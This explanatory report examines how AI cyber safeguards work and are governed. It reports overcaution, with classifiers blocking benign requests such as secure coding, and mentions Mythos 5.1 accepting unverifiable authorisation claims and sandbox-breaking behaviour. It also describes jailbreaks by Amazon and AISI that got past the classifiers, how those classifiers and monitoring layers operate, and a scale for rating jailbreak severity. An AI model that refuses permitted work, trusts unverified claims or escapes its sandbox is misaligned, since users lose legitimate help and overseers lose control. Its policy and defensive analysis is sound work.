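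If officials believed that the jailbreak exposed everything Mythos could do, a few days' shutdown while they investigated would have been defensible as an emergency measure. They could not have worked out in an afternoon which answers to block, and a hosted model can be switched back on later. An 18-day shutdown is harder to defend. Anthropic said on the first evening that other public models could find the same flaws, and officials could have checked this by running the same tasks on those models.

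The two sides settled the dispute with the new classifier, which controls the model's outputs, and promises about future releases. The licence requirement mainly gave the government leverage to get these. Export law offers a more orderly way, because it lets the bureau attach conditions to a licence. The bureau might have licensed Fable 5 on condition that Anthropic block the reported behaviour by a certain date. Officials would still have been supervising a model's answers under a law written for shipments, but Anthropic and its customers would have known what was required of them.

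Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project think tank, wants Congress to create graded remedies instead. The remedy for a narrow jailbreak would be a patch and monitoring. Greater uplift would lead to narrower access and better logging, and only an acute threat would justify an emergency order. An independent agency would have 72 hours to check an urgent claim and 30 days to publish its findings. Under this scheme, Amazon's report would probably have led to roughly the patch Anthropic delivered, but no shutdown.

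The obvious difficulty is staffing, since CAISI, the agency Rasser would build on, has about 30 people and has received around $30 million since 2024. Rasser replies that an emergency review would only have to check one claim against tests the agency had already run. That seems realistic for a report like Amazon's, because the main question was whether other models could do the same thing.

Only days before the order, Amodei had argued in an essay on AI policy that the government should be able to block a model if outside testers found its risks unacceptable, with protection against arbitrary or political decisions. Anthropic therefore objected more to how the government used such a power than to the power itself.

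Any such scheme also has to allow for some failures. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that nobody can yet build a useful model that is impossible to jailbreak, so requiring one would rule out all useful models. Anthropic similarly said on 12 June that the standard applied to Fable 5 would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. Regulators then need a way to tell a jailbreak that exposes routine debugging from one that exposes a working attack on a power grid. No agreed measure existed in June, and Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

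## How Anthropic's classifiers sort cybersecurity requests to Fable 5

The classifier that helped end the June dispute was added to a system that had been sorting requests to Fable 5 since its launch. After the model returned to general use, Anthropic published a list of the cybersecurity tasks that this system should block or allow, divided into four categories, with reasons. In practice, the classifiers also block many requests that Anthropic would prefer to allow, partly by mistake and partly on purpose.

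### The four categories

"Prohibited use" covers work that helps attackers far more than defenders. Examples are sabotaging power or water systems, tampering with logs to hide an intrusion, and writing ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly do some of these activities, such as testing whether an attack can evade antivirus software. It still prohibits these activities because they can do great harm and are often part of real attacks.

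"High-risk dual use" covers the work professionals do when a company hires them to try to break into its systems. It includes penetration testing, developing exploits, moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network, and assessing the security of industrial control systems and payment networks. These tasks imitate an attack, so the legitimate version differs from the criminal one only in who does the work and whether the owner has agreed to it. Anthropic plans to block the whole category until it has better ways of limiting access to people it trusts.

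"Low-risk dual use" covers tasks that defenders do more often than attackers, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, testing the encryption protocols that protect web traffic, and finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction of them.

"Benign use" includes writing secure code, repairing known flaws, investigating incidents from logs, taking malware apart to see how it works, and explaining textbook material. Such help is almost impossible to abuse, so Anthropic counts any block of it as a false alarm. These classifiers don't cover some related activities, such as fraud without malware and cheating in video games, though separate classifiers block some of them.

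Adding the missing check to the furniture shop's code after someone has found the flaw would be benign. Looking for flaws in that code would be low-risk, since plenty of models would find the missing check. A program that exploits the flaw to fetch a stranger's receipt would probably count as exploit development, which is high-risk, and a program that sends every customer's receipt to an attacker's server would be prohibited. The shop's engineer might well want the first program to test the repair, but Fable 5 would probably refuse to write it.

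### Vulnerability finding

Anthropic classifies finding a vulnerability as high-risk, and something Fable 5 should not do, if other widely available models could not easily find it. Finding a vulnerability that those models could easily find is low-risk, and Anthropic would rather have Fable 5 find and fix it.

Anthropic accepts that attackers also learn from published flaws and patches but argues that defenders gain more, citing the security community's long experience and the US government's general support for responsible disclosure. When many models can find the same flaw, blocking one of them deprives defenders of a repair, while attackers only have to switch models. Blocking does more good when no other model could find the flaw.

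This means a task can move from one category to the other without any change to Fable 5. One of Anthropic's own tests, OSS-Fuzz, shows how quickly that can happen. It measures how often a model can find a way to crash fully patched open-source software without hints about where to look. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Mythos 5 succeeded on 80.0% of targets in June and Opus 4.8 on 61.5%. By September Anthropic had released Opus 5, which scored 79.4%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1. Within three months, a model on general release had nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws on this test.

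Opus 5 had not caught up with Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws. When Anthropic gave the models crashes from an older version of Firefox, with some of the browser's defences removed, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 5 in 52.4%. So there was still good reason to treat writing exploits more strictly than finding flaws.

Anthropic changed the rule with Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. It may look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, as Opus 5 already could, but not in compiled binaries, the versions of programs that machines run. Anthropic considers searching binaries more typical of attackers, who often lack the source code, but accepts that some people have innocent reasons to do it. For example, a hospital checking the software in a scanner it has bought may have only the binary.

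The new rule is much easier for a classifier to apply. A classifier can usually detect whether a user has supplied source code, but it can't predict how hard a flaw will be to find, because nobody has found it yet. A request to look for flaws in a file reads the same whether the file has a missing check or a bug that only a handful of experts would notice. The system also can't run the file through every rival model before it answers.

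But the source-code rule also lets Fable find flaws that no other model can, which Anthropic originally wanted to prevent. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found were missed by every other frontier model it tested, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. If the September rule still applies, some users of the latest Fable could find such bugs in open-source software, whose code attackers can also read.

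The original test also has a weakness, because the least cautious developer can loosen it for everyone. A new release by any developer, including Anthropic, can make it acceptable for Fable to find a flaw that it previously should not have found.

### How a request gets blocked

Anthropic checks traffic in two stages. First, a small detector called a probe reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The model computes these numbers anyway, so the probe needs little extra compute and can run on every conversation. If the probe flags a conversation, a separate language model examines it, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block.

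To train this second model, Anthropic collected examples of forbidden exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most, and added attacks generated by automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks carried out by agents because it thinks these make widespread abuse possible.

Anthropic tested the classifiers on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to build exploits for known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. The flags may come late because an agent's first steps can look like ordinary programming, but the delay means the model can do some of the work before it is blocked. The benchmark's requests were also undisguised, while a real attacker might hide the goal.

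On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, and the user is notified. In its launch announcement, Anthropic called this a far better experience than a refusal. It also said that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered any of Fable 5's safeguards, which include classifiers for biology, chemistry and distillation as well as cybersecurity.

Passing blocked requests to Opus 4.8 limits what an attacker can gain, because anyone can already use that model directly. Opus 4.8 also has safeguards, which Anthropic relaxes for organisations it has vetted. It is much worse at attacks, producing working exploits in 8.8% of attempts in the Firefox test, about a tenth of Mythos 5's rate. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 provides no uplift over Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, which is true as long as the classifiers catch the requests.

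Some security professionals were still annoyed. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, as saying that Fable 5 rejected anything tangentially related to cybersecurity, including requests to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said that asking the model to "write secure code" was enough to trigger the safeguards. Anthropic puts secure coding in the benign category, so this was an error by its own standard.

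In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that such complaints used the wrong comparison. Anthropic was never going to give everyone Mythos 5, he argued, so the practical alternative to getting Opus 4.8 for about 5% of requests was getting it for all of them. This is a good answer for someone who uses Fable 5 mainly for work outside security, but it is less help to people like Palmiotti, whose ordinary work falls mostly in the areas that Anthropic blocks.

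### The safety margin and the June classifier

Many of these blocks were deliberate. A classifier in effect scores how suspicious a request is, and the developer chooses the score that triggers a block. Anthropic sets that score low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls these probably harmless requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request has to look clearly safe to get an answer from Fable 5.

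The margin also makes jailbreaks less dangerous. If a trick gets a user only slightly past the classifiers, the answer will probably be one that Anthropic blocks purely as a precaution. According to Anthropic, this happened in the Amazon research that led to the model's withdrawal. But a wide margin also produces more bypasses to report, and an official who hears only that someone got past the safeguards can't tell whether the model produced a routine bug report or a serious attack.

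Anthropic says the classifier it added in June stops the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It says the few answers that get through may contain some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.

Anthropic said it was now making programmers' work harder to block outputs that much weaker models could produce. Preventing uplift can't justify that on its own, but the burden was small compared with the benefit of getting Fable 5 back on the market.

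The 99% figure applies to one technique, so it doesn't measure how well Fable 5 resists attacks in general. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But dozens of blocked attempts from one account would be easy to notice if a person or an automated system reviewed the account's history.

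Anthropic reports that CAISI considered the safeguards "extraordinarily strong" with or without the new classifier. CAISI was judging how hard they are to break. A classifier that blocked every request would also be very hard to break, so programmers can't infer from CAISI's judgement how often Fable 5 will interrupt them.

At the launch, Anthropic disclosed that Britain's AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a short initial testing period, while an outside bug bounty found none in more than 1,000 hours. A skilled team with enough time can get past even very strong safeguards, and Anthropic says that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. It aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect attackers before they use one on a large scale.

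### An invented example with 10 million requests

Most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks will be harmless if harmful requests are rare. In a made-up example, suppose Fable 5 receives 10 million requests and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful requests and 9,999,000 harmless ones. The table compares two classifier settings.

| Invented setting | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
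|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% detection, 1% false alarms | 990 | 10 | 99,990 |
| 99.9% detection, 5% false alarms | 999 | 1 | 499,950 |

About one blocked request in 100 is harmful at 99% detection, compared with about one in 500 at 99.9%. The stricter setting catches nine more harmful requests but blocks 399,960 more harmless ones, or roughly 44,000 for each additional harmful request it catches.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the nine requests would have led to. Sending 400,000 people to Opus 4.8 might be justified if one of the requests would have helped someone shut down a hospital's network, but it would be a waste if all nine were for exploits that any other model would write. Uplift therefore matters a great deal, even to a developer that can't measure it well.

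The result also depends heavily on what share of requests are harmful. If 1 request in 100 were harmful, the setting with 99% detection would catch 99,000 harmful requests and block 99,000 harmless ones, so half of its blocks would be correct. Anthropic's two-stage design uses this effect. The probe removes most of the obviously innocent requests, so the second model judges a smaller group in which harmful requests are more common.

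### Fewer blocks in Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic has since tried to reduce the false alarms. It gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because the model was better at attacks, but reported fewer mistaken blocks than with Fable 5 at launch, especially on secure coding and incident response. Anthropic said Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, again as the more heavily safeguarded counterpart of a Mythos model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Pogorelec reports that in early testing it blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and about 60% fewer in cybersecurity. Its classifiers still block penetration testing and exploit generation. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

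The fall in blocks is good for users, but it is not an error rate and provides almost no evidence about robustness. In the invented example with 99% detection, the classifier blocks 100,980 requests, of which 990 are harmful. If it missed all 990, total blocks would fall by less than 1%. When harmful requests are this rare, a 60% drop would consist almost entirely of harmless requests getting through, and it could occur whether the classifier blocked all the harmful requests or very few.

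Anthropic hired several outside testers to try to break Fable 5.1's safeguards. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on tasks that required exploits for publicly documented flaws, and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Gray Swan, a security company, used an automated attacker to seek answers to 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful ones to two, both dual-use.

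Gray Swan's attacker also got Fable 5.1 to identify known vulnerabilities in code and sometimes to write inputs demonstrating them. Anthropic's current policy permits this, although Amazon's researchers caused an international shutdown in June by doing something similar. These tests support Anthropic's view that Fable 5.1 is hard to misuse, but the claim about Fable 5.2 needs the same kind of evidence, because the tests covered only Fable 5.1.

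Blocked cyber requests to Fable 5.2 still go to Opus 4.8, although blocked biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5. Keeping the older model limits what attackers can get. But as Fable improves and the fallback model stays the same, honest users lose more capability each time the classifiers wrongly block a request.

### What a request does not reveal

Better classifiers will not solve every problem, because the text of a request often does not show the user's intent. A penetration tester and an attacker can send the same request, and both can claim that the network's owner has given permission. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. Identity checks can supply some of the missing context, but a classifier that sees only the conversation has to block both requests or allow both.

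Harm can also be assembled from answers that are each acceptable on their own.

Anthropic replies that classifiers are only one of several layers, alongside the model's own refusals, access controls and analysis of past use. To allow that analysis, it keeps all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability for 30 days, including business customers' traffic. It says it doesn't train new models on this data, logs each time an employee views it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. Customers with confidential code still have to accept that Anthropic will hold it for a month.

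Several imperfect layers can work well together. If the classifier in the invented example missed ten harmful requests and the model refused nine of them, the model would answer only one. In practice the layers may miss the same requests, because wording that disguises an attack from the classifier may also disguise it from the model. Later analysis is useful partly because it draws on different information, such as the account's other activity.

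Another approach is to limit the form of the output. Since August, business customers have been able to run Mythos 5 through Claude Security, a product that scans their code and returns a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested repairs. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), users don't interact with the model directly, so they can't ask it for an exploit. A person must review and approve each patch before anyone applies it.

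This avoids much of the difficulty of judging requests, but it works only for jobs that Anthropic or its partners have defined in advance. Someone investigating a break-in needs to ask questions that nobody planned for. It also still matters whether the customer owns the code, because a list of unpatched flaws is valuable to an attacker. Anthropic says the product is for scanning "code you own", but a stolen copy of source code looks the same as the original.

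## The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, rates a particular method of bypassing a model's safeguards by how dangerous it is, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Anthropic began writing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners in response to the June dispute, and published a draft in early July along with its list of classifier categories. Anthropic hopes developers and governments will use the scale to discuss new findings in consistent terms.

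Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof in June that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every hostile prompt. If a government treated every jailbreak as an emergency, it would probably face an emergency with each new model.

### The four axes

A scorer rates a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets from it, while ease of weaponisation and discoverability describe how soon it could lead to a real attack.

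| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker AI models give the same help | Expert-level output, or a large saving of experts' time, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
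| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or nearly as easy to find |

Capability gain is another name for uplift, and its top score is 4. Anthropic lowers the score if the model produces many answers and only an expert could pick out the ones that work, because the attacker then still needs the expertise the model was supposed to replace. This matters less for exploits, because an attacker can test them to find out which ones work.

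Capability gain is about skill in cybersecurity, while ease of weaponisation is about skill with language models. A jailbreak scores high for gain and low for ease if it produces exploits few professionals could write but takes a prompting specialist a week to get working. A one-line jailbreak that yields only textbook material on web security scores low for gain and high for ease.

Discoverability depends partly on how the finder behaves. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores 0, but it would get the full score if the reporter posted it online. That is a reasonable measure of the danger today, but another team could still find the same technique, and a criminal group with similar skills would not tell Anthropic. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that AISI jailbroke Fable 5 in single-turn conversations within hours and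 extended the technique to longer agentic tasks within days.

### From four scores to a level

The scorer adds the four scores, and the total determines the level: none or "informational" (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection, a way of sending unauthorised commands to a website's database, is CJS-0 if it comes from common tutorials.

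If capability gain is zero, the finding is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. Otherwise, reviewers can raise the calculated level if they think the sum understates the danger, but they cannot lower it. They might raise it because the developer has no quick fix, the jailbreak is worse in combination with others, or a single output is alarming enough by itself, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.

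Adding up scores for such different things has precedents, though it looks crude. The Drupal project, which makes software for building websites, rates flaws in that software by adding points on six metrics and sorting the total into five bands, according to its *Security risk levels defined*. CJS's addition also has a mathematical defence. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below, and on that kind of scale, adding points amounts to multiplying risks. If each point stood for a tripling of risk, 2 points for capability gain and 1 for breadth would mean 9 × 3 = 27 times the risk, the same as any other total of 3. Anthropic's *Attack Navigator*, which describes a separate score for people who misuse its models, notes that conventional cyber risk equations multiply threat, vulnerability and impact.

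Zero capability gain needs its own rule. On a tripling scale, a score of 0 multiplies the risk by 1, leaving the risk from the other axes unchanged. This works for discoverability, because a secret technique can still do harm, but a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new adds no risk even if everyone knows it.

Adding the scores makes sense only if a point represents about the same severity on every axis, which Anthropic has not shown. Suppose a widely posted prompt gives beginners slightly more help than ordinary tools do. It scores 1 for capability gain and 3 on each of the other axes, for a total of 10. Another jailbreak gives experts dangerous help they can't get elsewhere, but it works on few targets, takes great skill and is known only to its discoverer. It might score 4, 1, 1 and 0, for a total of 6. Many officials would worry more about the second, especially if its discoverer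 worked for a hostile government. Reviewers could raise the second jailbreak's level but couldn't lower the first's.

0DIN, which pays outside researchers for jailbreaks, has an older score with explicit weights that runs from 0 to 10. The formula in its *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives 25% of the weight to the share of vendors affected, 15% to the share of models, and 30% each to flexibility across subjects and the danger of the outputs. By that formula alone, a jailbreak with harmless outputs could score 7 if it worked on every model and every subject. Under CJS, the rule on zero gain prevents such a result.

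### Log4Shell in December 2021 and today

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to explain the shifting baseline. Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, a component that many Java programs use to keep logs. The flaw let attackers run their own code on a vulnerable server without logging in.

Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model into finding Log4Shell in December 2021, and assumes that no other tool or model could have found it then. The capability gain is large, so the jailbreak is serious. A technique that worked only on Log4Shell would score 0 for breadth, but reviewers could still raise the level, because Anthropic meant that option for single outputs as alarming as this one. A jailbreak that produces the same answer today is CJS-0, because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it, so the attacker learns nothing useful.

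This is a sound judgement of the answer but a less reliable one of the safeguards. A technique that gets a model to find Log4Shell today might also get it to find a flaw that nobody knows about yet, and a test on an old flaw can't show whether it would. Yet a responsible researcher has good reason to demonstrate a jailbreak on an old flaw, since using a new one could create a working attack on real systems. That precaution could result in a score of zero for the researcher's report.

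A developer can avoid this mistake by privately testing the reported technique on harder tasks before scoring it. Similarly, CNAS wants government testers to reproduce each attack and its variants, then run them against models from several companies.

### Scoring Amazon's report

This table applies the scale to the June dispute as an illustration. Neither Anthropic nor the government assigned the scores.

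| Axis | If Anthropic's account is right | If the administration's account is right |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because weaker models found the same flaws and reproduced the exploit | About 4, because the jailbreak unlocked Mythos-level cyber abilities |
| Breadth | Not scored | High, because it unlocked all of those abilities |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not scored | Unclear, because the effort involved is not public |
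| Discoverability | Not scored | Low if the finders kept it secret, but higher if six companies found it independently |
| Level | CJS-0 | Probably CJS-3 or CJS-4, if necessary after reviewers raise it |

The two accounts end up at least three levels apart on the scale, and they first diverge on capability gain. The scale could not have settled which account was right, but officials using it would have known to ask for evidence on whether the technique worked on tasks that weaker models fail. Neither side published a test of that.

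A cautious scorer might therefore have called the capability gain unknown. The draft explains how to score a gain of zero but not what to do when nobody has run the right test.

### The comparison with CVSS

Anthropic cites the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, as the kind of standard that jailbreaks lack. Security teams have used it for about two decades to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains it.

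In FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0*, base metrics describe qualities of a flaw that stay the same over time and in every setting, threat metrics cover what changes over time, and environmental metrics cover what is particular to one user's systems. If nobody has assessed the threat or the environment, the score assumes the worst. Applying that default to CJS would rate an untested jailbreak's capability gain as high until someone showed otherwise. Developers would have a strong reason to test quickly, but in June the same default would have supported shutting down Fable 5 over what may have been routine bug reports.

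CVSS and CJS both help people decide which problems to deal with first, but they rate different things. The security company Snyk reports that Log4Shell received a CVSS score of 10.0, and the qualities behind that score have not changed since 2021. The CJS-0 in Anthropic's example reflects how little a model adds by finding the flaw now, so a hospital with an unpatched server should go by the CVSS score.

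Jailbreaks are also harder to characterize than software flaws. A software flaw affects particular versions of a program, and a patch usually removes it. But a jailbreak may work only once in fifty attempts, or only on some tasks, and the classifier that blocks it may also block harmless requests. Anthropic acknowledges that software flaws are generally easier to find and fix.

The newsletter Resilient Cyber warns mainly about how people will use the score. Companies and agencies used CVSS severity to decide what to patch first, though research the newsletter cites found that severity alone was no better a guide to risk than picking flaws at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since dropped CVSS-based patching deadlines for federal agencies in favour of a decision process that also considers whether attackers are exploiting the flaw. Another system, EPSS, estimates the chance that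 attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days.

CJS has no axis for actual use. Its discoverability axis covers whether attackers could obtain the technique, not whether any have. The developer of a hosted model can check for actual use more easily than most software companies can, because it can search its own logs for the technique and count the accounts that used it.

The newsletter also objects that CJS ignores where the model is deployed. A jailbreak of a customer service chatbot is much less serious than one of an agent that can change a company's live systems. This objection is strong when an attacker hijacks somebody else's agent, but weaker for the misuse that CJS mainly addresses, in which a user wants help attacking another network and can choose whichever service provides it.

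For that kind of misuse, a more important omission is how long the jailbreak lasts. CNAS proposes four axes of its own, including "depth", which separates jailbreaks that work for a single reply from those that last through a long conversation or an extended agentic task. A jailbreak that works for only one reply would be of little use in an hours-long attack like the one on AISI's Zero Energy network.

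### Who does the scoring

Measuring capability gain requires access to the jailbroken model, a set of hard tasks and a fair comparison with other tools. The model's developer has that access and can usually arrange the rest, so it will often do the scoring, even though it has the most to lose from a high score.

The baseline leaves Anthropic some discretion. Anthropic compares the output with what attackers can get from "publicly deployed resources", and its June outline included weaker AI models among these. But a rival's hosted model may be able to write an exploit yet refuse to do so for the public. If the scorer counts what that model can do with its safeguards off, the capability gain looks smaller than it is for a real attacker. Open-weight models raise this problem much less, because anyone can remove their refusals.

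In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue from experience against letting developers grade the jailbreaks of their own models. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks as an independent researcher, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several leading developers. They write that the companies listen but dispute how severe the findings are, and decide alone when to fix them. They support CJS, and want every developer to publish a rubric detailed enough for an outside expert to apply. Under their proposal, a researcher who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. If the company overruled the expert, its leaders would have to sign off, and the case would appear in published statistics.

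The newsletter Resilient Cyber would rather move the work to an industry body such as OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software risks. OWASP is developing AIVSS, a scoring system for AI flaws in general, which had reached version 0.8. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and admits to being biased. CNAS would give the job to CAISI and the National Security Agency.

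Government scorers would have no product to protect, but they may want to justify a decision the government has already made. In June, the administration had already restricted Fable 5 when the argument over severity became public, so a low score would have embarrassed the administration. Whoever does the scoring, outsiders need to see the reasons for the score on each axis, even if the prompts and outputs stay secret.

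### Programmes for reporting jailbreaks

A scale is of little use if people who find jailbreaks don't report them. In August 2024 no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic was then testing an invitation-only bug bounty for universal jailbreaks through HackerOne, which runs such programmes. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes another, opened the following year to test unreleased safeguards.

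Anthropic and OpenAI now both pay for jailbreaks that produce information on biological and other weapons of mass destruction, but require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that the agreements can last indefinitely and cover even jailbreaks the company has fixed. It is also unclear whether a researcher may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* says the company sets rewards with an internal rubric and decides at its sole discretion which findings qualify.

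Anthropic is much more open about cybersecurity. In July it launched a HackerOne programme through which anyone can report jailbreaks of Fable 5 without signing such an agreement. Researchers may publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to the pressure Anthropic was under after the export order. That is plausible, though cyber findings are also safer to discuss than instructions for a biological weapon.

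The cyber programme doesn't pay researchers, however. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has warned that a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market if legitimate channels don't pay well. People who find the most valuable cyber jailbreaks therefore have the least financial reason to report them to Anthropic.

Other developers offer less. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it relies on feedback buttons and forms in its products. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits is part of the reason, since a company's record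 of a danger may be used against it.

They exaggerate when they write that researchers outside the bounty programmes have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving such weapons. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for universal jailbreaks that produce information on biological threats, though the form does not cover narrower jailbreaks.

In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse, modelled on a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. It would accept reports all year, grade them by one standard, and tell every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. Developers would have a limited time to fix the problem before the researcher could publish. In July, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the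 Carnegie Mellon centre, though developers are free to ignore the reports.

### A draft without a second user

Anthropic invited comments on the scale in July, but it does not appear to have published a revised version or answered these criticisms in detail. In late November, Anthropic still called the scale an "early draft" on its page. The drafting partners include three of the largest technology companies, but neither they nor any government appears to have formally adopted the scale.

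Adopting the scale would achieve little unless each level led to particular responses. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic has promised to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Its June announcement gave no deadlines for less severe cases and did not suggest what a government should do at any level. CNAS does list possible responses, roughly from least to most drastic: a patch for the specific jailbreak, a broader repair of the safeguards, access only for users with verified identities, and a public shutdown.

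## OpenAI's access tiers for cybersecurity work

OpenAI already limits some cybersecurity help to users it has verified, even without a jailbreak. The right answer to a request can depend on who sends it. A hospital engineer and a ransomware gang might ask for the same exploit, and a classifier that sees only the text can't tell them apart. A company that has checked the engineer's identity and employer can help the engineer and refuse the gang.

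### The argument for credentials

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) turned this idea into a general design. Most safety systems infer a user's purpose from the conversation, where the user can lie. Identity checks, links to an institution and government certificates are harder to fake.

In Wybitul's design, the developer and outside specialists sort sensitive material into categories by risk and decide which credential a user needs to see each one. As the model answers, a classifier assigns the output to a category, and the system checks whether the user has the matching credential. If not, it can refuse and name the missing credential. When the classification is uncertain, the system might allow the answer but log it more closely. In the worked example, which is from biology, anyone could get basic knowledge, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR would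 require an identity check costing less than $2, and details of viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate.

Such a system could reduce two kinds of error, one of which is refusing harmless requests. If the developer asks for credentials only where it would otherwise have refused, honest users gain an option and lose nothing. This is the stronger half of the argument, but it assumes that users without credentials would face the same refusals with or without the system. That may not hold, because a company that can send professionals to a separate programme has less reason to fix mistaken refusals for everyone else.

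The other error is answering harmful requests. An attacker can split a forbidden question into several that look innocent. Wybitul would refuse questions in the grey zone until the user is verified, so that clever wording alone wouldn't get an answer. But some people who used to get answers would then be refused. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. The figure would probably be much higher in cybersecurity, because many people use these models for programming, which includes looking for bugs.

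Cybersecurity also differs from biology in that permission depends on the target. A penetration tester can lawfully attack a client's network, but running the same program against another company without permission can be a crime. A credential that identifies the tester doesn't show whose network the exploit will be used against.

Wybitul tested none of this, so the practical evidence has to come from companies that have since tried something similar.

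### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

By the spring of 2026, OpenAI was running a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. According to TechRadar's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, the programme had grown to thousands of verified users and offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of the general model that refused requests less often and could reverse-engineer compiled software.

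OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes three levels of access that the company offered with its next model, GPT-5.5. Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer restrictions on work such as malware analysis. A separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for people who had the owner's permission to attack a system.

In June OpenAI put the programme under the Daybreak name. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* lists Daybreak's other parts, including an agent that scans code and Patch the Planet, a project with the security firm Trail of Bits to repair open-source software.

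OpenAI introduced its current tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, on 10 August. Blue is mainly for defence and Red for authorised attacks and advanced research. Leading models had been refusing many defenders' requests at high rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Also on 10 August, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber to Red customers. It trained the model to be better at specialised security work and to refuse less of it.

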